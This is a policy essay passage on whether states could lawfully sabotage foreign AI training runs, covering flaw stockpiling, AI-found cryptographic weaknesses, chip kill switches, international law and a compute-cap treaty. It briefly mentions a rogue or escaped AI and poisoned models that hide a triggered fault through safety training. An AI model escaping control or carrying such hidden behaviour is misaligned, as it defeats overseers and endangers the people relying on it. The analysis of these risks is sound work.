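Even a low rate becomes a high risk for a large collection. If a state holds *n* flaws, and others have an independent chance *r* of finding each one within a year, then

chance that others find at least one = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With 20 flaws and RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent, the chance that at least one is rediscovered is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 per cent. At a rate of 20 per cent, the top of the second study's range, it is about 99 per cent. The last row below uses an invented rate to show how faster discovery could change the result.

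| Annual chance for each flaw | One flaw held for six weeks | One flaw held for a year | 20 flaws held for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 69% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 20% | 99% |
| 50% (invented) | 7.7% | 50% | over 99.9% |

If a flaw has a 69 per cent chance of rediscovery, the chance of disaster is lower, because the finder may be an honest researcher who reports it. Users then become safer and the state loses only a tool. The danger comes from rediscovery by criminals, rival states and perhaps AI systems.

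The assumption that each flaw is rediscovered independently of the others also may not hold. In 2017, three teams independently reported Meltdown, a flaw present in most Intel processors made since 1995. New ideas and tools can expose several hidden flaws at about the same time. This makes it more likely that a state will lose none of its 20 flaws in a given year, but also that it will lose many at once. Theft can also expose many flaws at once, and neither study's rediscovery rate includes it. The thieves who took EternalBlue had other NSA exploits too.

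### AI and the search for flaws

AI systems are now very good at finding flaws. Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because it could quickly find and exploit critical flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic instead gave large technology companies, security firms and banks early access through Project Glasswing. According to CPO Magazine, the project very quickly exposed deeply hidden flaws. The model found one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

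The long lives that RAND measured depended on few people having the skill and patience to look for flaws. AI makes both much easier to get. Different groups may also use the same model, or models with similar training, and so find the same flaws. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026. If the agency kept secret a flaw that the model had found, it would have to expect anyone with an equally good model to find it too.

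This strengthens the case for disclosure. Keeping a flaw secret becomes riskier, because an enemy is more likely to learn of it, and less useful, because the flaw will probably stay usable for less time. A state that can find new flaws quickly also loses less by disclosing one.

If a product contains thousands of flaws, fixing one does little to stop an attacker who can easily find another. The security specialist Dan Geer argued similarly in 2014 that the value of disclosure depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. Defenders can use AI to search for whole classes of flaws, but somebody still has to write the fixes and persuade users to install them. As defenders remove the flaws that are easy to find, the few that remain will also become more valuable, which will tempt spies to keep them secret.

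Defenders also need access to the models. In June 2026, after a government ban led Anthropic to suspend access to its models, more than a hundred executives asked the administration to lift the ban. They complained that it had taken "the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The executives were partly protecting their own businesses, but a government that restricts these models while its spies use them will tend to find flaws sooner than the people who could fix them.

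### The cryptography dispute of 2026

AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

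Three days earlier, in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA had warned that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use", though it saw no immediate and widespread threat. It urged people to protect themselves by moving faster to post-quantum cryptography but kept the details secret, which is close to the middle course that the 2017 rules allow.

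Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News. The agency was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can discover with AI, and a requirement that it see significant findings first. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that it was unclear whether every company had paused and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research.

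The NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking foreign codes, conflict here. Nothing in these reports shows that it is using the weaknesses against anyone, and its public warning came sooner than even the companies expected. A permanent right to learn of each new weakness before the public would be more worrying. That interval could be long, because although a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, everyone who uses a weak form of encryption has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace theirs and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

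*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval, although both companies had reportedly paused the work she wanted to continue.

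Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The pause has a downside if rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. On those figures, Anthropic went about two-thirds of the American lead without looking for weaknesses that it could have warned people about. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, the range Amodei mentioned, the pause used between a sixth and a third of it. Goldwasser's case against a long pause therefore seems strong. The case for withholding the methods is also strong, because even a few months' secrecy would give more people time to switch.

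The dispute also weakens an old justification for keeping flaws secret. American intelligence officials have long distinguished flaws that "nobody but us" could exploit, such as those that require an enormous amount of computing power. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The need for so much computing power no longer protects the public from every rival, now that private companies have some of the world's largest computer systems and Chinese developers are trying to catch up.

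### Tracking and disabling exported chips

A state that controlled the chips used by foreign AI projects could reach those projects without keeping any flaws secret. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location and require sellers to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

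In a fairly simple location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This helps find smuggled chips but can't turn them off. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence gives the exporter more power, because the exporter can refuse to renew it. A remote kill switch would stop the chip on command.

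China objected before any of this became law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a back door (a hidden way in). The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied having any back doors, and its security chief, David Reber, argued publicly that kill switches would help hackers and hostile states. Chinese officials nonetheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

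Reber had a commercial reason to object, but a disabling function does create a security problem, because someone can steal the keys or commands that trigger it. In 2024 American officials confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information that the companies had collected for court-ordered surveillance by American police. If thieves or a rogue AI obtained the keys to a worldwide kill switch, they could disable computers that hospitals depend on, or those that defenders were using to hunt the AI.

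The objection is weaker against a location check that buyers know about and can inspect, because a thief who stole its keys could fake a chip's location but not stop the chip from working. A secret kill switch would be a retained vulnerability built in on purpose, with all the usual risks. Both lose their value if customers turn to other suppliers. If a developer in B switched to Chinese chips, A would find the developer harder to track and could not shut off its chips this way.

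### The case for keeping some flaws

When White House cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce published the 2017 rules, he defended keeping some flaws secret. He argued that the government needed to keep a select capability for use against extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered. A reckless AI project would fit that description, especially if its developer hid failed safety tests from its own government. The RAND study partly supported Joyce's position, finding that the benefits of keeping a flaw secret sometimes outweigh those of disclosing it, as Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* reported.

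American disclosure also wouldn't persuade rivals to disarm. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with a body linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. China already has much the same early access to flaws that the NSA is considering, despite a UN norm that encourages states to report flaws responsibly. But this is a better argument for finding and fixing flaws quickly than for keeping them secret, because if China knows about a flaw, American silence leaves American developers open to Chinese spies.

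A narrow version of retention is easier to defend. Suppose A keeps one flaw secret for the six weeks of the training run, in a product that few people outside the company use. At RAND's rate, the chance that others would find it in that time is about 0.7 per cent. Even at the invented rate of 50 per cent a year, it is less than 8 per cent, and few people would suffer if they did. A would need to set its own date for telling the maker, because the annual review in the American process is far too slow for this. It could also prepare a fix in advance and report the flaw at once if anyone else seemed to be using it.

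The main difficulty is that, as with any cyber sabotage, A would have to break in long before it knew whether the run was dangerous. Once inside, it could report the flaw immediately, because a fix wouldn't remove an implant already in place. Reporting it then would protect other users sooner, but the fix might prompt the company to search for intruders, and A would still have broken into a developer that might prove harmless.

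A would also have to be sure that its own AI developers weren't using the product to contain their models. Its officials probably couldn't check this without asking the developers, who might guess from the question where the flaw was.

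## International law on attacking foreign private developers

Suppose A keeps the flaw secret and its hackers use it to stop the training run with six weeks left. The company loses 24 days, but no one is hurt and its chips still work. B's investigators later trace the intrusion to A. No treaty deals with sabotage of AI projects, so A's legal position depends on the UN Charter and on customary international law, the general practices that states accept as binding. Governments mostly agree that this law applies to computer networks, but they disagree about what it forbids there. Only 37 states have published positions, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

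It makes little difference that the company is private, because B's sovereignty covers the computers on its territory whoever owns them, and B's government would bring the complaint. If the company had rented machines in a third country, that country might be able to complain too. A couldn't avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor, because a state is responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control.

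### Sovereignty

A state violates another state's sovereignty if it exercises its power on that state's territory without permission. Governments disagree about whether a state does this merely by hacking into computers there.

France's defence ministry declared in 2019 that any cyberattack on French systems breaches French sovereignty, according to *National position of France (2019)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. In France's view, the breach occurs as soon as a foreign state penetrates a system, even if nothing happens afterwards (Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019)). The African Union, which has 55 member states, also considers any unauthorised access unlawful. It opposes requiring a minimum level of harm because it fears that powerful states would abuse such a rule (CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*).

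According to the German government's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021), a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage and may do so if it causes a substantial software failure. A break-in with negligible effects is not enough. By this test, a 24-day stoppage at a large data centre would probably be a violation, while an implant that only read the company's safety tests probably wouldn't.

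Britain does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule of international law. Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* that the general concept of sovereignty was not a clear enough basis for banning anything beyond intervention, which is prohibited by its own rule. The United States has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

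The best-known expert study, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), is close to the German view. Most of its experts do not regard installing malicious code in a foreign system as a violation of sovereignty in itself. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* counters that sovereignty has traditionally included the right to keep foreign officials out altogether. If an agent from A picked the lock of the company's office and photographed its files, B would hardly need to prove damage to show that its sovereignty had been violated.

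*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to national interest. Countries that are mostly victims of hacking want a strict rule, while those with strong hackers want more freedom to operate. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. He may be right, but customary law also depends on what states do, and the most capable ones still break into each other's networks.

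### Prohibited intervention

Even Britain accepts that one state may not coerce another over matters the other may decide for itself. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. The protected matters include a country's political, economic and social system. A state's policy towards its AI companies is almost certainly among them, unless the state has given up some of that freedom in a treaty.

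Coercion is harder to establish. Germany looks for conduct that manifestly bends a government's will and that the foreign state intends as interference. B's government may not have known about the training run, and A wanted to stop a machine rather than change a policy. Braverman read the rule more broadly, so that an operation could be coercive if it took away a state's control over something it was free to decide, even if it forced no identifiable decision. Her examples included shutting down hospital computers, cutting off power and disrupting systems that support lending across the economy. Stopping a private training run is very different from these examples, though the data centre might also serve hospitals or banks.

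A public threat may be easier to condemn than secret sabotage. The African Union considers that threats can be coercive and that a failed attempt at coercion is still unlawful. Under MAIM, A would threaten to wreck certain AI projects to make B's government restrain its developers. The threat is an attempt to change B's policy, so it fits the definition of intervention better than a secret operation does, even if it succeeds and A never damages anything.

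### Use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* judges whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of conventional attacks. The ICJ had used that phrase in the Nicaragua case to identify armed attacks, the gravest uses of force. Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also look mainly at an operation's consequences, according to the International Law Blog (2026). Germany considers how severe and immediate the effects are, how deeply the attacker has intruded and how organised the operation is.

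A 24-day stoppage without damage would almost certainly not count as a use of force. However, France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could count as one, and gives the example of penetrating military systems to weaken French defences. A's argument that it had not used force would therefore be weaker if the company were building its model for B's armed forces.

An intrusion that permanently wrecks thousands of chips might be a use of force. The African Union says that permanently disabling civilian objects may be one. Destroying a few servers probably wouldn't qualify, but destroying a data centre might. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but no state has made that claim, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*.

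A missile strike by state A on a developer's building in state B would be a use of force even if the building were empty. If the damage were serious, the strike would probably also be an armed attack, and B could then use force in self-defence. B's response would have to be necessary and proportionate, but it wouldn't have to be limited to hacking or to A's data centres. The UN Charter also bans threats of unlawful force, so A may not threaten to bomb a data centre unless it would have a right to bomb it.

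The table applies these positions to four things A might do.

| What A does | France and the African Union | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's files | Violates sovereignty | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Stops the run for 24 days | Violates sovereignty | Probably violates sovereignty | Unlawful only if coercive |
| Permanently wrecks the chips | Violates sovereignty and may be force | Violates sovereignty and may be force | May be force; otherwise unlawful only if coercive |
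| Fires a missile at the data centre | Force | Force | Force |

Corn and Jensen (2023) argue in *“Attacking” Big Data* that the United States could sabotage China's AI development without crossing any of these legal thresholds. Their main example is data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from. Poisoning breaks no equipment, and its effects may stay hidden for months or years, so a victim would struggle to prove a loss of function.

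Data poisoning, like any hidden tampering, is a very poor choice for safety. Kurosaki notes that a poisoned model can behave normally until something triggers the fault, and that the fault can survive standard safety training. A state that followed the law's incentives might still choose poisoning over openly stopping a training run.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. An attack also damaged one in Bahrain. An article from Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The strikes interrupted services at banks and elsewhere. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the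 Line of Fire*, 2026). The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the data centres had any military use.

Lawyers distinguish a state's right to use force at all from the rules on what it may attack during a war. A Just Security analysis of the strikes deals only with the wartime rules, which apply equally to aggressors and victims. Under these rules, a commercial data centre can become a lawful target if an army relies on it. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether the data inside could also be a target, and whether staff could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The attacker must also consider harm to civilians, which can spread well beyond the building. In 2021 an accidental fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

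These rules wouldn't give A permission to strike, because A is at peace with B. Even if A chose a data centre full of military software and took every care to spare civilians, the strike would violate the Charter unless A had a right to use force.

If a foreign company owned the damaged data centre, it might seek compensation under one of the 2,660 international investment agreements in force (Leeds Beckett University, 2026). But these agreements normally let an investor sue the country that hosts the investment, so B could have to defend a claim for damage caused by A's missile.

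### When B's government answers for the company

A would have a better case if B had broken the law first. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state comply with its obligations. It must be proportionate and must not involve force. Since only states can be the target of countermeasures, A would have to show that B's government was responsible for an unlawful act.

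One way is attribution, which treats the company's conduct as the government's own. The Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, allow this if a government instructs, directs or controls the company in that conduct. Subsidies and general encouragement are not enough. B's government has left this company alone, so attribution would almost certainly fail.

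Due diligence is a better argument. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The African Union applies this duty to computer networks. In its view, a government that knows or should know of an unlawful act must take the steps it reasonably can, but need not guarantee success. Britain doubts that customary law yet contains such a duty for cyberspace.

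B's government may not know about the training run, and the company hasn't yet violated A's rights just by training a model. A could argue by analogy with environmental law, which requires states to take care to prevent serious cross-border harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. It relies on human rights law and the precautionary principle, the idea that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. If courts accepted this argument, B could be in breach for failing to regulate the company. A would also be in breach if it let its own developers take similar risks. The article also argues that states have a duty to cooperate against the threat, which would be hard to reconcile with secret sabotage.

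A could strengthen its legal position by warning B. Once B's officials had read the engineers' messages, they couldn't plead ignorance, and if they did nothing, A could argue that they had failed to exercise due diligence. But the warning would also reveal A's spying and might lead the company to find the implant. If B refused to act, its failure of due diligence may, in France's view, justify countermeasures but never force.

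Secrecy causes another difficulty. The International Law Commission expects a state to give notice before taking countermeasures. According to Just Security, Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that this requirement should not apply to responses to covert intrusions, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. France also allows exceptions in urgent cases. But even without a notice requirement, a countermeasure is supposed to persuade the other state to obey the law, and B has no reason to start regulating the company if it believes that a faulty server stopped the run.

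### Necessity and forecasts of catastrophe

Under Article 25 of the same Articles, a state can plead necessity even if B has done nothing wrong. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency can't plead necessity.

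The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other efforts had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and nobody protested. The oil was visible to everyone, whereas the company in B has produced only worrying test results and an unfinished model.

The ICJ considered a less certain danger in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary had stopped work on a system of dams on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The court accepted that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, but found that the damage Hungary feared was too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to respond.

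General forecasts of AI catastrophe would probably fail this test. Suppose that forecasters gave the run a 10 per cent chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll of 100,000 would be a strong reason to want the run stopped, but the court's test was certainty, not expected harm. A could reply by citing a passage from the commission's commentary, also quoted by Germany, under which some uncertainty doesn't rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A might then argue that the risk itself is the peril and already exists, as it does for a town below a cracked dam, which wouldn't be expected to wait until it was certain the dam would burst.

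A court would accept this argument more readily if it rested on the engineers' own messages rather than on a survey of experts, because the engineers know this particular model. However, they mainly say that they can't predict what it will do.

The other conditions are even harder to meet. A would have to show that it had no other way to protect itself, which would be difficult if it had never asked B to intervene. B could also reply that A had contributed to the emergency by letting its own companies race. If the sabotage only delayed the disaster by 24 days, A could hardly claim to have protected anything. A plea of necessity would be much stronger against an AI system that had already escaped and was causing damage. It wouldn't excuse a missile strike in either case, because necessity does not override the ban on the use of force.

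### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments extend this right to an attack that is about to happen. France accepts pre-emptive self-defence when an attack is imminent and certain but rejects preventive self-defence. Germany says that a state may not strike a prospective attacker that has not yet started an attack. The African Union wants further study of imminent threats and favours a narrow reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

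A training run is not an armed attack, and the company doesn't intend to attack anyone. The Lieber Institute article summarising Corn and Jensen's chapter concludes that even China's national AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. This is a significant concession, because Corn and Jensen are otherwise sympathetic to the legality of sabotage.

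Israel made a similar argument about a future danger after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saying it had acted in self-defence to stop Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

Some campaigners want states to accept a broader right of self-defence. *Article XII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to prevent the development of superintelligence. A treaty could show that its members shared this interpretation, but it couldn't remove the Charter's protection from a country that refused to sign.

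### Spying

States have traditionally treated spying as something international law does not forbid in itself. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers had taken the background records of more than 21 million people. Officials suspected China, but a former director of the CIA and NSA called the hack "honorable espionage work". On the traditional view, A did nothing unlawful by reading the engineers' messages, though on the African Union's view A broke the law as soon as it entered the network without permission. According to Kurosaki, Austria has also taken the position that industrial cyber espionage can breach sovereignty.

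Corn and Jensen extend the traditional tolerance of spying to sabotage because they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They are right that no rule bans sabotage as a category, but many acts of sabotage would still violate sovereignty under the German test, which depends on whether the system still works. The comparison with spying is most convincing for operations that change almost nothing, and those would not delay a dangerous project.

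### The UN's voluntary norms

Governments have also agreed on standards of behaviour that are not legally binding. A UN group of experts set out 11 of them in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report. Three matter most here:

- States should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity that breaks their obligations under international law.
- They should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for technology, and should try to prevent harmful hidden functions in products.
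- They should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and should share information about remedies.

The infrastructure norm covers only activity that is already unlawful, so whether it applies depends partly on the legal disputes it might have helped to avoid. Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain has described its AI computing facilities as "critical strategic assets", so it would struggle to deny that B's data centres deserve similar protection. A secret kill switch in exported chips would conflict with the supply-chain norm. Keeping a flaw secret to use it for sabotage goes against the purpose of the reporting norm, though the norm does not require governments to disclose every flaw.

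The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security, took over discussion of these norms, which remain voluntary, in 2026. It held an organisational session in March and its first full meeting in July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Its two working groups both deal with critical infrastructure. At the July meeting, several delegations raised the danger of disruption to data centres. There were also calls to avoid duplicating the UN's separate discussions of AI governance. Sabotage of AI projects could easily be left out of both discussions.

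### How much the law restrains states

Governments that discover foreign hackers usually respond with measures that would be lawful whether or not the hacking broke international law. The United States indicted Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014 and has since sanctioned and indicted other hackers linked to foreign states. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after a cyberattack on its government's computers. When France published its position on international law in cyberspace in 2019, it noted that no state had categorised a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

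A's officials could reasonably conclude that breaking international law would have few consequences for them. B might expel some diplomats and charge hackers it would never catch. A court might never hear the case, since Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. After losing the Nicaragua case, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States has treated the ban on force as optional in its recent actions in Venezuela and Iran.

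But A would also help make the rules that apply to its own developers because, as Braverman said, customary law develops from what states do and say. Kurosaki argues that Britain and the United States already face this problem. They have resisted a strict sovereignty rule because it would restrict their own hacking, but they now want to protect their AI models from theft. If China copied the weights of an American model without damaging anything, Washington would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion unlawful, and therefore no clear basis for countermeasures. It could still impose sanctions, but its allies would find it harder to agree on a stronger joint response.

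This drawback is modest, because a legal rule would not keep Chinese hackers out of an American data centre. It is greatest for the country with the most valuable AI projects to protect, which is also likely to have some of the best tools for sabotage.

The damage to the law depends largely on what A says after B catches it. Kurosaki cites the ICJ's reasoning in the Nicaragua case that a state which breaks a rule but denies doing so leaves the rule's authority intact, while a state that claims a right to break it may weaken that authority. Secret sabotage followed by a denial would therefore do less damage to the law than an open policy of deterrence. To make its threats believable, A would have to claim a right to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and B could cite that claim when it attacked A's projects.

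## Sabotage as a way to enforce an international agreement

Claiming a right to sabotage dangerous AI projects is risky for state A while each government decides for itself which projects are dangerous, because state B could claim the same right against A's companies. The risk would be smaller if both states had signed an agreement that defined dangerous projects. A would then lose little by letting B enforce a limit that A's own companies already obeyed.

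### Force alone and force behind a rule

Suppose A acts alone and disrupts the training run with six weeks left. The company broke no rule. B's officials have seen no evidence and don't know what would satisfy A, and A's own companies are still training. Other governments have no particular reason to take A's side.

Suppose A and B had both banned training runs above a certain size, and A learned that the company had exceeded the limit. A could ask for an explanation and then for an inspection. If B refused both, other members could stop selling it chips. A would consider sabotage only after that. B would know exactly how to end the dispute. A would only need to show that the run was too large, which is much easier than showing that the company would lose control of the finished model.

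An agreement would also make a short delay more useful. Sabotage would have to hold the project back only until inspectors or sanctions could stop it, and the agreement would keep the attacking state's own developers from using the time to pull ahead. The operation would be just as hard to control as it would be without an agreement, though, and the target state might still retaliate.

### The draft agreement

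*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a moratorium, based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a much fuller draft for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that treaty members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades later.

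The red line is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The last column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
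| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine | Over two years |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. A limit on training compute will therefore stop some harmless models. But A would no longer have to guess at the managers' intentions, because the draft treats any unauthorised project over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

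Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor its use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Members would also track new chips, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

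The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so

years until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2

Without the research ban, after four years a developer with half a million dollars' worth of chips could do in a week what the agreement now forbids. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so enforcement is conceivable, but it would seriously intrude on scientific life.

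In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably not capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves, so members could keep using them. That assumption now looks outdated, because Rendall and colleagues think that AI is arguably speeding up its own development. If so, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

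### From a complaint to an attack

Suppose that A and B have both joined and the company has hidden its training run. When A complains, B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, A can ask the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, for a short-notice inspection. Once the council agrees, B has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The process takes about six days plus the council's deliberations, well within the six weeks that remain.

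If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make B give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that attacks must explain publicly, as soon as security permits, what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

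Cyber sabotage is better suited to this procedure than to a campaign to stop AI development. A 24-day delay achieves little by itself, but it would give inspectors time to reach the site. The hardened company in the earlier illustration lost only 5.5 days, so A's sabotage would not quite give inspectors enough time there, even if the council decided immediately.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert war, since states that fear superintelligence may attack if they have no alternative. But a member with "credible evidence" can attack without permission, and the council reviews its decision afterwards. A government could call almost any training run an emergency, because every run has an end date. A country that never joined would also have made no promise not to retaliate.

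Leaving the draft agreement would be harder than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country leaving the draft agreement would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that others may still attack a dangerous project. These terms would discourage countries that plan to cheat from joining and then leaving, but they might also discourage honest countries from joining.

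### When states would pause without force

The less a government wants to cheat, the less force an agreement needs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The model values a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control at *C*, so *C* = 2 means that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

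Suppose the two are level, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. By the model's formulas, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This comes to about 0.57 if *C* is 1 and 0.45 if *C* is 2, so the state cheats in the first case and pauses in the second. The break-even value of *C* is about 1.6. But if a state expects its rival to race, pausing leaves it with only an 18 per cent chance of winning and does little to prevent a catastrophe, so it will pause only if *C* is above 8.9.

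The formulas give these ranges of *C* for three situations:

| Situation | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, loser gets nothing | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Level, loser gets 30 per cent of the prize | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| One far ahead, loser gets nothing | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

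In the middle ranges of the first two rows, inspections could be enough, because each state wants to pause if it can be sure the other has. In the third row, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, so it has little need to gamble, but the state behind is tempted to. Assuring that state that the leader has paused won't help, so someone would have to restrain it.

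Roussel and colleagues do not model enforcement, but a penalty for racing is easy to add. In the first situation with *C* at 1, racing is worth 0.572 and pausing 0.5, so an expected penalty of just over 0.072 would make racing worse than pausing. If the other members had a 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to equal about 29 per cent of the value of winning. With a 75 per cent chance, about 10 per cent would be enough, so better inspections can replace much of the force needed to deter cheating.

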